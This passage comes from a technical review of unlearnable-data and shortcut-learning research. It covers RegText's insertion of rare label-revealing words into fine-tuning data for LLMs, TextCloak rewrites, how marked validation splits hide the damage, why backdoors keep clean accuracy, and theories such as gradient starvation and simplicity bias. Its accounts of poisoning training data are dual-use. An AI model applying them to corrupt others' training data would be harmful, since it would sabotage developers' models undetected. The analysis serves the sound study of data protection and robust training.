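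Fang, Li and colleagues got a similar result in *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, using noise designed to withstand adversarial training (training a network on deliberately perturbed pictures). When they altered 80% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.32%, almost the same as the 83.37% from training on the clean 20% alone. When they altered all of it, accuracy was 15.38%. They point out that CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so even a fifth of them is a substantial dataset. On a task with fewer or harder examples, accuracy would probably start to fall when a smaller share of the pictures was altered.

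Some kinds of altered data do much more damage when only part of the training set is altered. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy, while adding the other half in altered form reduced it to 69.68%. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to rewrite questions so that fine-tuning on them would do as much harm as possible. They then fine-tuned another model on 1,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science quiz, after replacing 20% of them with rewritten versions. Its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2%.

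These methods were designed to cause errors on clean data, not to reveal the label. An inserted token also marks the examples it applies to, so a network can learn one rule for marked text and another for the rest. A fluent rewrite has no such marker, which plausibly explains why the damage spreads to clean questions, though neither experiment tests this directly. Whatever the reason, the finding that leaving some training data clean protects accuracy applies to label-revealing tokens and similar fixed patterns, but not to every kind of altered training data.

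### Ordinary words as label tokens

Symbols such as "@" are easy to remove. Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2025), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, use ordinary words instead, in a method that they call RegText. It ranks each word $w$ in the training data for each label $y$ by a score that, with their settings, is

$$\log_2 \frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)} - 2\log_2(1 + F_w).$$

The first term measures how strongly the word is associated with the label, based on how often they occur together. The second uses $F_w$, the number of times the word occurs, to lower the score of common words. The highest-scoring words are therefore rare and occur mostly in one class. For example, RegText inserts "piston" into sports news, presumably because of the Detroit Pistons basketball team, and "karzai" into world news. One altered sentence begins "Bernie Ecclestone has launched a stinging attack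 piston on Silverstone".

RegText leaves the labels unchanged and inserts words at random positions, so the inserted words are redundant tokens with high coverage. On AG-News and IMDB, each class has one inserted word. RegText does not change texts of ten words or fewer. Java and colleagues give the insertion rate as 1% of a text's words, but their printed examples contain two insertions in texts of about 25 words, so the rate is worth checking before repeating the work.

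They fine-tuned six language models on the altered data. A pretrained language model can often classify a review before any fine-tuning, so they also measured zero-shot accuracy, meaning accuracy with instructions alone. The table shows some of the results. The accuracies are on clean test data, except in the last column.

| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on clean data | Fine-tuned on RegText data | Training accuracy on RegText data |
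|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 96.7% | 82.0% | 99.9% |
| IMDB, Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.7% | 97.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| IMDB, GPT-4o mini | 91.6% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 100% |
| AG-News, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.5% | 91.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| AG-News, Mistral 7B | 64.0% | 92.0% | 53.0% | 100% |
| AG-News, GPT-4o mini | 77.9% | 98.0% | 83.5% | 100% |

RegText gave lower accuracy than clean fine-tuning in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by between 4 and 53 points. In nine of the 18, the model did worse than it had before fine-tuning. None of the models in the table fell to chance. Pretrained models generally resist unlearnable data better than networks trained from scratch, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) studies this resistance.

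The third dataset, Polarity, combines ten tasks such as detecting sentiment and toxic language. Java and colleagues tested on other tasks of the same general kind. To find out how much the choice of words matters, they also ran a control on this dataset, inserting random words from its vocabulary at the same positions. Random words don't reveal the label, so a model can't use them as a shortcut.

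| Model | Zero-shot | Clean | Random words | RegText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 64.7% | 53.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 58.6% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 51.0% |

Random words lowered the base model's accuracy by 11.1 points and RegText lowered it by 18.8, so about 59% of the loss occurred without any label-revealing word. For the Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions, the losses were 4.4 and 14.8 points, so the share was about 30%. The paper's appendix lists a lower RegText score for the base model, 40.9%, which would reduce that model's share from 59% to 47%.

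A large part of the damage therefore isn't due to a shortcut, and most likely comes from fine-tuning on text with stray words in it. Java and colleagues ran this control only on Polarity, so the share for IMDB and AG-News is unknown. Stray words can hardly explain the whole fall from 91% to 38% on AG-News, but without the control we can't tell how much of it is due to shortcut learning. For the same reason, any experiment that inserts words into real text needs a version with uninformative words.

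Java and colleagues also report that RegText works better than the word-replacement search of Li and colleagues. This comparison is unfair because the search covered far less of the data. It was so slow that they applied it to only 3,200 of 96,000 AG-News articles and 500 of 22,500 IMDB reviews, and left the rest clean. At 2% to 3% coverage, a redundant token should have almost no effect on clean accuracy, and on IMDB the results were within 0.4 points of those from clean data.

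In tests of RegText on Polarity at different levels of coverage, the harm was greatest when every example had inserted words, but accuracy stayed below the zero-shot level even at 80% coverage. This is worse than on SST2, where 80% coverage lowered BERT's accuracy by 2 points. One difference is that Li and colleagues chose the unmarked examples at random, whereas RegText left the shortest texts unmarked. Texts of about a dozen words or fewer may be a poor sample from which to learn the task.

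The effect nearly disappears outside classification. Zhao and colleagues applied RegText and the word-replacement search to six datasets of reasoning, mathematics, programming and similar tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the modified data. RegText reduced average accuracy from 69.4% to 67.6%, and word replacement reduced it to 67.5%. Adding five random tokens to the end of each question did slightly more harm, reducing it to 66.7%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak results to the lack of class labels in such tasks. A single word can reveal a label such as "positive" but not the solution to a mathematical problem.

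### Why a held-out split can hide the failure

If every example in a dataset contains an inserted token, a random validation split will contain the tokens too, so a network that relies only on them will score close to 100% on it. The developer is then measuring performance on a shortcut test set but mistakes it for the original validation data.

The problem persists at high partial coverage. If a share $c$ of the examples carry a token, then accuracy on a random split is

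$$A_{\text{split}} = c\,A_{\text{marked}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{clean}}.$$

If 95% of the examples are marked, a network that gets every marked example right but only 70% of clean ones will score 98.5%. The developer would notice the problem only by evaluating the unmarked examples separately, which requires knowing that the marks exist.

Huang and colleagues explain this by noting that ordinary testing assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. A random split of marked data satisfies this assumption, so the test correctly measures how well the network will do on more marked data. The assumption fails only when someone uses the network on clean text.

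Developers can't detect the problem from training curves either. Java and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's loss fell faster and further on RegText data than on clean data. Llama 3.1 8B got 100% of its training articles right when trained on altered AG-News data, compared with 92% when trained on clean data, but the model trained on altered data got only 38% of clean test articles right. A developer who compared the two training runs would have chosen that model. Using a marked validation split to decide when to stop training also favours whichever version of the network uses the token best.

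The reliable check is to test on examples from outside the marked dataset. This is easy in an experiment because the researcher still has the unmodified source data. Someone who scraped text from the web has no such copy and would need to collect and label clean examples independently.

### Why backdoors leave clean accuracy intact

Huang and colleagues considered using backdoors to protect data but rejected them because a backdoored network still works well on clean examples. Java and colleagues give the same reason.

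Attackers need the model to stay accurate on clean data, and it does when only a small share of the training examples contain the token and the token overrides the rest of the text. In the "mb" attack on film comments that He and colleagues describe, the sentiment of the relabelled comments contradicts their new labels, so the network can fit them only by learning the trigger or memorising them. The rest of the data are clean and teach the network to classify comments by sentiment.

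If an attacker put a redundant trigger into every example, the network might learn the trigger equally well, but it could fail on clean text. The victim would then discover the problem in the first test on ordinary comments. Very high coverage with relabelled examples carries a similar risk, because fewer clean examples remain to teach the task.

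## Why does training settle on the token and then stop learning the content?

When every training review carries a redundant token, a network could fit the data using the token, the content or both. In practice it learns mostly the token. A model with only two features explains much of why this happens.

### One error signal for both features

Suppose that a classifier receives two numbers for each review. The number $t$ is 1 if the review contains the positive token and −1 if it contains the negative one. The number $c$ summarises the content and is above zero for praise and below zero for criticism. The classifier multiplies them by weights $a$ and $b$, which start at zero, and converts the sum into a probability $p$ that the review is positive:

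$$u = at + bc, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The sum $u$ is the logit. Let $y$ be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is $p - y$, so the gradients for the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (p-y)\,t, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (p-y)\,c.$$

Training moves each weight against its gradient, and the gradients for the token and the content both contain the factor $p-y$, called the residual. Its size is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. This doesn't depend on which feature produced the prediction, so the content's gradient shrinks as soon as the token makes the prediction accurate.

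| Logit from the token alone, towards the correct label | Probability of the correct label | Residual | Content's learning signal, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | the same |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.119 | 4 times weaker |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 75 times weaker |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | 1,500 times weaker |

Training slows but never quite stops. If we follow the token's weight alone and make the steps very small, the time needed to reach a logit of $u$ is proportional to $e^u + u - 1$, so reaching 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. The remaining signal is tiny but not zero, and the content had a much stronger signal in earlier steps. Li and colleagues, who saw BERT's gradients nearly vanish early in fine-tuning, therefore go too far when they conclude that no information can leak from the text into the model in this state.

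The token's own signal shrinks by the same factor, so whichever feature reduces the shared residual first has the advantage. Suppose that $c$ always has the correct sign but is only a tenth the size of $t$. Its weight then grows a tenth as fast, and its contribution to the logit is a hundredth of the token's. When the token contributes 5, the content contributes 0.05, which on a clean review gives the correct label a probability of just over 51%. The prediction is still correct, and it becomes wrong only if something stronger outweighs the content, such as a slight bias towards one label or details that the network memorised from particular reviews.

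Each example has its own residual error, so in the mixed datasets of Bastings and colleagues, the texts without a complete shortcut kept providing a signal for learning the content.

### Why the token comes first

The simplest text classifier has one weight per word and adds up the weights of the words in a review. The gradient for a word is then the sum of $p-y$ over the reviews that contain it. At the start, every positive review contributes −0.5 and every negative one 0.5. Take the hypothetical 12,000 reviews again, with #1 in every positive review, and suppose that two ordinary words are distributed as follows:

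| Word | Positive reviews with the word | Negative reviews with the word | Size of the first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 6,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| wonderful | 480 | 120 | 180 |
| film | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The first training step moves the weight of #1 almost 17 times as far as the weight of "wonderful". The content consists of many words like "wonderful", each of which occurs in a minority of reviews and gets partly conflicting gradients. The gradients for #1 all point the same way. Since the token doesn't occur in the source text, ordinary reviews can't reverse this change in its weight.

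In a real network, the token has an embedding instead of a single weight, and the embedding gets a gradient only from texts that contain the token. These gradients depend on the surrounding words, so they agree less perfectly than in the table. Many networks train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. With Adam, it matters less how often the token occurs and more how consistently its gradients point in the same direction.

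Networks can learn a shortcut even when the gradients for its tokens are inconsistent. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the token #0 occurs about equally often with both labels, so its gradients should largely cancel at first, but Bastings and colleagues' networks learned that shortcut almost perfectly too.

Pretraining can reduce the token's advantage over the content, because a model like BERT already represents a good deal about sentiment, while a new token starts with no meaning. Li and colleagues found that when they trained a randomly initialized LSTM on their most effective word replacements, its gradients stayed near zero throughout. They suggest that BERT took longer to reach that point because it had to overcome what it had learned in pretraining.

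### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They analysed a small network on a task where every example of a class contains one feature and a share $\lambda$ of them also contain another. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfect evidence. Suppose that training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Under their assumptions, an example with only the rarer feature then gets a probability of at most

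$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda \ln((1-\delta)/\delta)}}.$$

If the rarer feature is in 10% of the examples and training continues to 99.99% confidence, the theorem limits the network's confidence to 72%. Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe the network as unable to classify such an example, but in their model the probability of the correct label always stays above 50%, so the network would still classify it correctly. The theorem also depends on one feature being rarer. With $\lambda = 1$, the limit is $1-\delta$ and there is no starvation.

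In their experiment, they brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats and trained a standard network on them. The network correctly classified 100% of the modified test photographs but only 43.2% of the originals. They attribute this to the frequency of the brightness cue, but they didn't vary the frequency to check. The score below 50% suggests that brightness was still influencing the answers, because even an unmodified photograph has some brightness, whereas a clean review has no inserted token.

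Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*. It describes an extremely wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights, on a task with two labels. A feature in this theory is a direction in the space of weights, which they obtain by a singular value decomposition of the network's gradients on the training examples. Each feature has a strength $s$ in the data, and the trained network has a response $z^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

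$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0,$$

which means that making feature 1 stronger reduces the network's final response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the same examples contain a little of both. The proof tracks one variable for each training example, and this variable is the residual. It covers only weak overlap between two features, and its features need not correspond to anything a person would name. If token and content had the same proportions in every example, the decomposition would merge them into a single feature.

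Pezeshki and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment, training an ordinary network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When a narrow vertical gap separated the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate and drew a nearly straight boundary. When they shifted the points slightly to close the gap, it used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and Adam did not produce the curved boundary while the gap was there.

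Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits:

$$L = \sum_i \left[ -\ln p_i(\text{correct label}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,u_i^2 \right].$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raises the loss on very confident predictions, so relying more heavily on a feature the network has already learned reduces the loss by less. In the linearised theory, the penalty removes the interaction through which learning one feature hinders the learning of another.

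The researchers tested spectral decoupling on Colored MNIST, where a network must tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and can use the digit's colour as a shortcut. The colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey pictures. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only misleading colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was less confident, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test data, as is usual for this benchmark, and caution that this would not be possible in general.

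### Is the network making a mistake?

In Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the digit matches the label only 75% of the time. The colour is more reliable in the training data, so a classifier that follows it when the two disagree is more likely to predict the training label. Spectral decoupling did better on the test partly by giving up training accuracy, which was 70.0% instead of 91.1%.

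When an inserted token is always right, no rule can have a lower expected loss on the training distribution than one that follows the token with near certainty. Following the token fails because the training data differ from the task the developer had in mind.

For a token that is right 90% of the time, we can calculate how much weight it deserves. If the two labels are equally common and there is no other evidence, the correct logit is the log-odds

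$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

If the token's errors are also unrelated to the content once the label is known, the token should add or subtract 2.2 from the logit that the content justifies. Suppose the content of a review gives a logit of −3, or a 95% chance that it is negative, and the token indicates a positive label. The correct total is −0.8, which is a 31% chance that the review is positive. A network that gives the token a logit of 5 gets a total of 2, or 88%, and confidently predicts the less likely label. The difference of 2.8 is excess reliance, which is an error even by the standards of the training data. A researcher could test for it by replacing #0 with #1 in the same text. This should change the logit by 4.4, and a larger change would indicate excess reliance.

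An imperfect token also starves the content much less. At a token logit of 2.2, the residual is 0.1 on the examples where the token is right and 0.9 on the tenth where it is wrong. For a content feature that is always right, the average signal is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18,$$

which is less than three times weaker than the initial 0.5.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) measured these signals in small transformers. The task was to decide whether the sum of five integers is odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. The calculation above predicts that, in a network using only the shortcut, a conflicting example should produce $r/(1-r)$ times as much gradient as an agreeing one, where $r$ is the share of agreeing examples. This ratio is 2.3 when $r$ is 70% and 9 when $r$ is 90%. The measured ratios were 2.4 and 8.8 in one-layer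 models with a single attention head, which nearly always remained stuck on the shortcut.

Two-layer models with two heads often escaped the shortcut. When the shortcut agreed with the true rule on 90% of training examples, 77% of training runs reached perfect accuracy on a conflict test set at some point. None did at 50%, where the shortcut is useless. Chou and Hoang argue that once the model fits the agreeing examples, the stronger gradients from the conflicting ones push it towards the true rule. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and the one-layer models also had strong gradients from conflicting examples, so such gradients are not sufficient. The result may also be specific to sums, because no single integer gives any information about whether the total is odd, whereas single words often indicate sentiment.

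Other work finds that networks can still learn the content when the shortcut is imperfect. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a maximally strong spurious feature suppresses learning of the real one in a two-layer network, and gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both features when the correlation is weaker. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on a version of Colored MNIST learned the colour quickly and that the digit became dominant later.

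### When the content alone would have been enough

Networks can rely on an imperfect shortcut even when the content predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut adds no information. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a linear classifier. Each example has a content feature equal to the label (1 or −1), a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise. The shortcut is ten times as large as the content feature, which makes it easier for the classifier to use.

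The classifier got all 1,000 training examples right, but even after 50,000 passes through them, it scored under 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and 30% of those where it didn't. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions.

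Puli and colleagues attribute this to how cross-entropy depends on margins. An example's margin is its logit, counted as positive if it points to the correct label. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, so when a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

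The size of the weights is their squared length, the sum of their squares. Using the content alone requires a weight of 1, for a squared length of 1. Because the shortcut is $B$ times as large, a weight of $1/B$ is enough to handle the examples where it is right. If there are $k$ exceptions and $d$ noise features, the classifier can fit the exceptions with small weights on the noise. Ignoring chance similarities between examples, the total squared length is about

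$$\frac{1}{B^2} + \frac{4k}{d}.$$

With $B = 10$, ten exceptions and 3,000 noise features, this is about 0.02. The rule that combines a shortcut with memorisation is therefore far "smaller" than the rule that uses the content, although a person would call the content rule simpler.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the content if the exceptions are few enough and $d$ and $B$ are large enough. For 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions, the proof would require more than four billion features, compared with 300 in the experiment. The theorem shows that the effect exists, but the experiment is better evidence that it occurs at ordinary sizes.

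This failure lowers accuracy even on the training distribution. On held-out data with the original 90% agreement between token and label, the classifier's scores imply an accuracy of about 84%, whereas using the content alone would give 100%. An ordinary validation split would therefore reveal the problem.

They propose encouraging equal margins. They prove that if there are more examples than features and every training example has the same margin, a linear classifier on this data must use the content alone. They tested four loss functions that penalise excessive margins, including spectral decoupling. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the shortcut, these raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%, averaged over two runs.

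In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiments on the same task, ordinary training reached 40.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 83.2% for spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay shifted worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points, so better tuning might have achieved part of the earlier gain. They think large values of both keep margins from growing too far. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which large updates, presumably from misclassified examples that conflict with the shortcut, repeatedly reset the network's growing reliance on it.

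Spectral decoupling helps under both theories, but for different reasons. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that it stops a strong feature from taking the gradient away from a weak one. Puli and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem assumes training examples with almost nothing in common. That assumption is false for their data, yet spectral decoupling still raised test accuracy to 100%. They conclude that it works by equalising margins.

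The margin theory applies best to a token with exceptions, because its proof requires examples where the shortcut is wrong. A redundant token that is always right can give every review the same margin, while the content gives a rave review a larger margin than a lukewarm one. Equalising margins then doesn't require learning the content, and might even favour the token. The shared residual explains this case better.

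### Do rare tokens produce larger gradients?

RegText inserts rare words, and Java and colleagues justify this with an argument about gradients. They claim that the total gradient a token's embedding receives during training shrinks in size as the token becomes more frequent. They start from the idea that rare events carry more information, so a token that occurs $f$ times among $N$ tokens has information content $-\log(f/N)$. They treat the gradient as the information that the token contributes to learning, set its total proportional to this quantity, and conclude that the total approaches zero as $f$ goes to infinity.

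The proportionality is only an analogy. A word's information content in this sense depends on how often it occurs, while its gradient also depends on the labels of the texts that contain it. A rare word that appears equally often in positive and negative reviews gets almost no net gradient.

The limit is also invalid because Java and colleagues let $f$ grow faster than $N$, but a token can't occur more often than all tokens combined. Its information content approaches zero only if it makes up nearly the whole dataset, a case they explicitly exclude. A token that accounts for 5% of all tokens still carries 4.3 bits.

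The total gradient for a label-revealing token grows with the token's frequency. In the one-weight-per-word classifier, the first gradient for the token #1 is 3,000 if it occurs in 6,000 positive reviews and 30 if it occurs in 60. Common words in natural text have small total gradients when their gradients cancel across labels.

Java and colleagues support the claim with an LSTM trained on product reviews and tweets, in which the total gradient was smaller for more frequent words. The measurement doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of cancellation, because rare words are more likely to occur with only one label by chance. The result is also weak evidence about their main experiments. They fine-tuned the open models with a form of LoRA, which normally leaves the embeddings fixed, so a large gradient on an embedding would not change it. The word "piston" is also no longer rare in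 the training data once RegText has inserted it into nearly every sports article.

Research on optimisers gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that rarity can slow learning. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that plain stochastic gradient descent makes slow progress on rare words in next-word prediction, while Adam largely avoids the problem. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies the same contrast in a simplified model. Both papers concern words that a model has to predict, so they don't directly refute a claim about input words.

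Rare words may still suit RegText because they rarely occur in other classes, where they would contradict the inserted pattern. The comparison with random words can't test this because the random words didn't reveal the label. A proper test would insert a rare word and a common word at the same positions in the same class. Li and colleagues' results with the symbol "a" suggest that rarity isn't necessary.

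## Why can an easy feature beat a more reliable one?

A token that is sometimes wrong predicts the label less reliably than content that is always right, but networks can still rely on the token, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did. So which feature a network uses must also depend on how easily it can use each one.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate these two properties. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a given network can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, they generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut feature $z_s$. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1, they drew the pair from a normal distribution:

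$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \sim \mathcal{N}\left( y\begin{pmatrix} \mu_s \\ \mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right).$$

The predictivity of each feature is the probability that its sign matches the label. A mean of 1.28 gives 90%, for example.

The network doesn't receive the hidden numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

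where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut vary over a wider range, which makes it more available without adding any information about the label. In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network first.

Because an imperfect shortcut can deserve some weight, Hermann and colleagues compare each network with the best possible classifier. They record the network's decisions $\hat{y}_i$ on $n = 900$ evenly spaced combinations of the hidden numbers and calculate

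$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left( \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big| \right).$$

If we code the decisions as 0 and 1, a network's reliance score is 1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the best classifier's score.

The right amount of reliance on a shortcut isn't obvious. If a core feature is right 90% of the time and a shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. If the shortcut is right only 78% of the time, the best classifier in this setup gives it no weight, because the two features are correlated and the shortcut adds no information about the label beyond what the core feature provides.

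When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In networks with a single hidden layer, the bias was small if the layer was linear, making the whole network linear. It was much larger if the layer used a nonlinear function, either ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) or tanh.

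This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier still relied on an amplified shortcut. The results probably differ because the data do. The classifier of Puli and colleagues could use noise features to memorise the exceptions. The examples of Hermann and colleagues vary in only two directions and the classes overlap, so a linear classifier can't memorise exceptions. It has a single best solution, which stays the same however much one feature is amplified. Linear classifiers therefore avoid this bias only under certain conditions.

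Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They measure how much the learned function changes when they rescale a feature, and find that a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $\alpha\mu$. By this rule, a shortcut with 85% predictivity overtakes a core feature with 90% once its amplification is 1.24 times the core feature's, and a shortcut with 60% needs about five times the core feature's amplification. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the proof uses an approximation of the network and assumes little variation within each class.

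For linear networks, they prove that the difference in sensitivity is always zero. In their analysis, rescaling a feature only multiplies a linear network's output by a constant, which doesn't change the measure. The difference would therefore be zero whichever feature the network used, so the experiments are better evidence for the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks.

In images, size can make a feature available. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label with different reliability, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. The network relied more on the larger circle even when the square's colour predicted the label better. They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. It classified birds on misleading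 backgrounds better when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

The inserted token #0 is easy for a model to pick up, plausibly because it is identical every time, while praise is worded in many ways. Its size can't be the reason, because it is one token in an IMDB review of about 200.

### Simplicity bias

An earlier explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour is right except on polar bears, while one that uses shape could be right nearly every time but has to learn a more complicated rule.

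They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In their artificial data, a linear feature has one class on each side of a single cut-off. A 7-slab feature has the two classes in seven alternating bands, so separating them takes six cut-offs.

Their most relevant experiment combined one easy but noisy linear feature with many 7-slab features. The linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the slab features was enough for 100%. Networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% on test data from the same source as the training data. Networks trained with the linear feature as well scored only 94.0% to 94.9%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled that feature between examples.

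Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows, so the networks must have memorised many of the exceptions, as Puli and colleagues' classifier did. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and chose each network by validation accuracy. Poor settings are therefore an unlikely explanation, although Shah and colleagues note that the search doesn't rule out settings that would help.

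They also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data where a linear feature and a 3-slab feature each predict the label perfectly. After a few training steps, the weights on the slab feature have barely changed, and the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

Shah and colleagues joined handwritten 0s to photographs of cars and handwritten 1s to photographs of trucks. Several large image networks classified these pairs perfectly by the digit. Swapping the photographs had no effect, although one of the networks could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

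*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same dataset and reports that networks generally do learn from the photographs, based on the top-ranked components of what they have learned. Both findings could be true, because a network can represent a feature internally without using it in its answers. Simplicity bias would then be extreme in the network's answers but not in everything it learns.

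*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also provides evidence from ordinary images. On tasks where the many high-frequency components (fine texture) predicted the label better, networks still often learned from a few low-frequency components (coarse patterns that change slowly across the picture).

How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built features from strings of bits, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive. Transformers were less affected by errors but had trouble with long strings, even with a lot of data. Multilayer perceptrons, plain networks of fully connected layers, showed the opposite pattern. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters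 and different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

### A token that competes with an XOR

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, follows a competition between an easy and a hard feature step by step. Each example is a list of $d$ values, all 1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two values differ and negative if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third value agrees with the label with probability $1-\lambda$, and the rest are random noise. The first two values represent the content, and the third represents an unreliable token.

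| First value | Second value | Label | Third value, apart from exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The first value is 1 in one positive row and one negative row, so it reveals nothing about the label on its own. The same is true of the second value. With the label written as $y = -x_1x_2$, the average products of label and input are

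$$E[y\,x_1] = -E[x_1^2\,x_2] = -E[x_2] = 0, \qquad E[y\,x_3] = (1-\lambda) - \lambda = 1 - 2\lambda.$$

If 10% of examples are exceptions, the third value has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. The first two values each have a correlation of zero with the label, and only their product gives information about it.

This difference affects the first gradients. LaBonte and Muthukumar use a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each active for about half of the inputs. At the start, the gradient on a unit's third weight is proportional to about $\tfrac{1}{2}-\lambda$, whatever its other weights are. The first two weights get a useful gradient only because they slightly influence which examples activate the unit. In a random unit with $d$ inputs, this gradient is smaller than the third weight's by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. With 10,000 inputs, the third value starts with an advantage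 of about 100 to 1.

Training then goes through these phases:

| Phase | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | very short | In each unit, the weight on the third value takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. |
| Ib | short | The weight on the third value grows exponentially until the network's predictions follow it. |
| II | most of training | The weight on the third value grows more slowly, and learning of the XOR almost stops. |

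In Phase Ib, the XOR weights also grow exponentially, but from much smaller starting values. Suppression begins in Phase II through gradient starvation, once the network predicts with high confidence on the examples where the third value matches the label.

Under the theorem, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third value agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even though the training run is long enough to learn the XOR if the third value were absent. Every step uses fresh examples, so memorisation plays no part.

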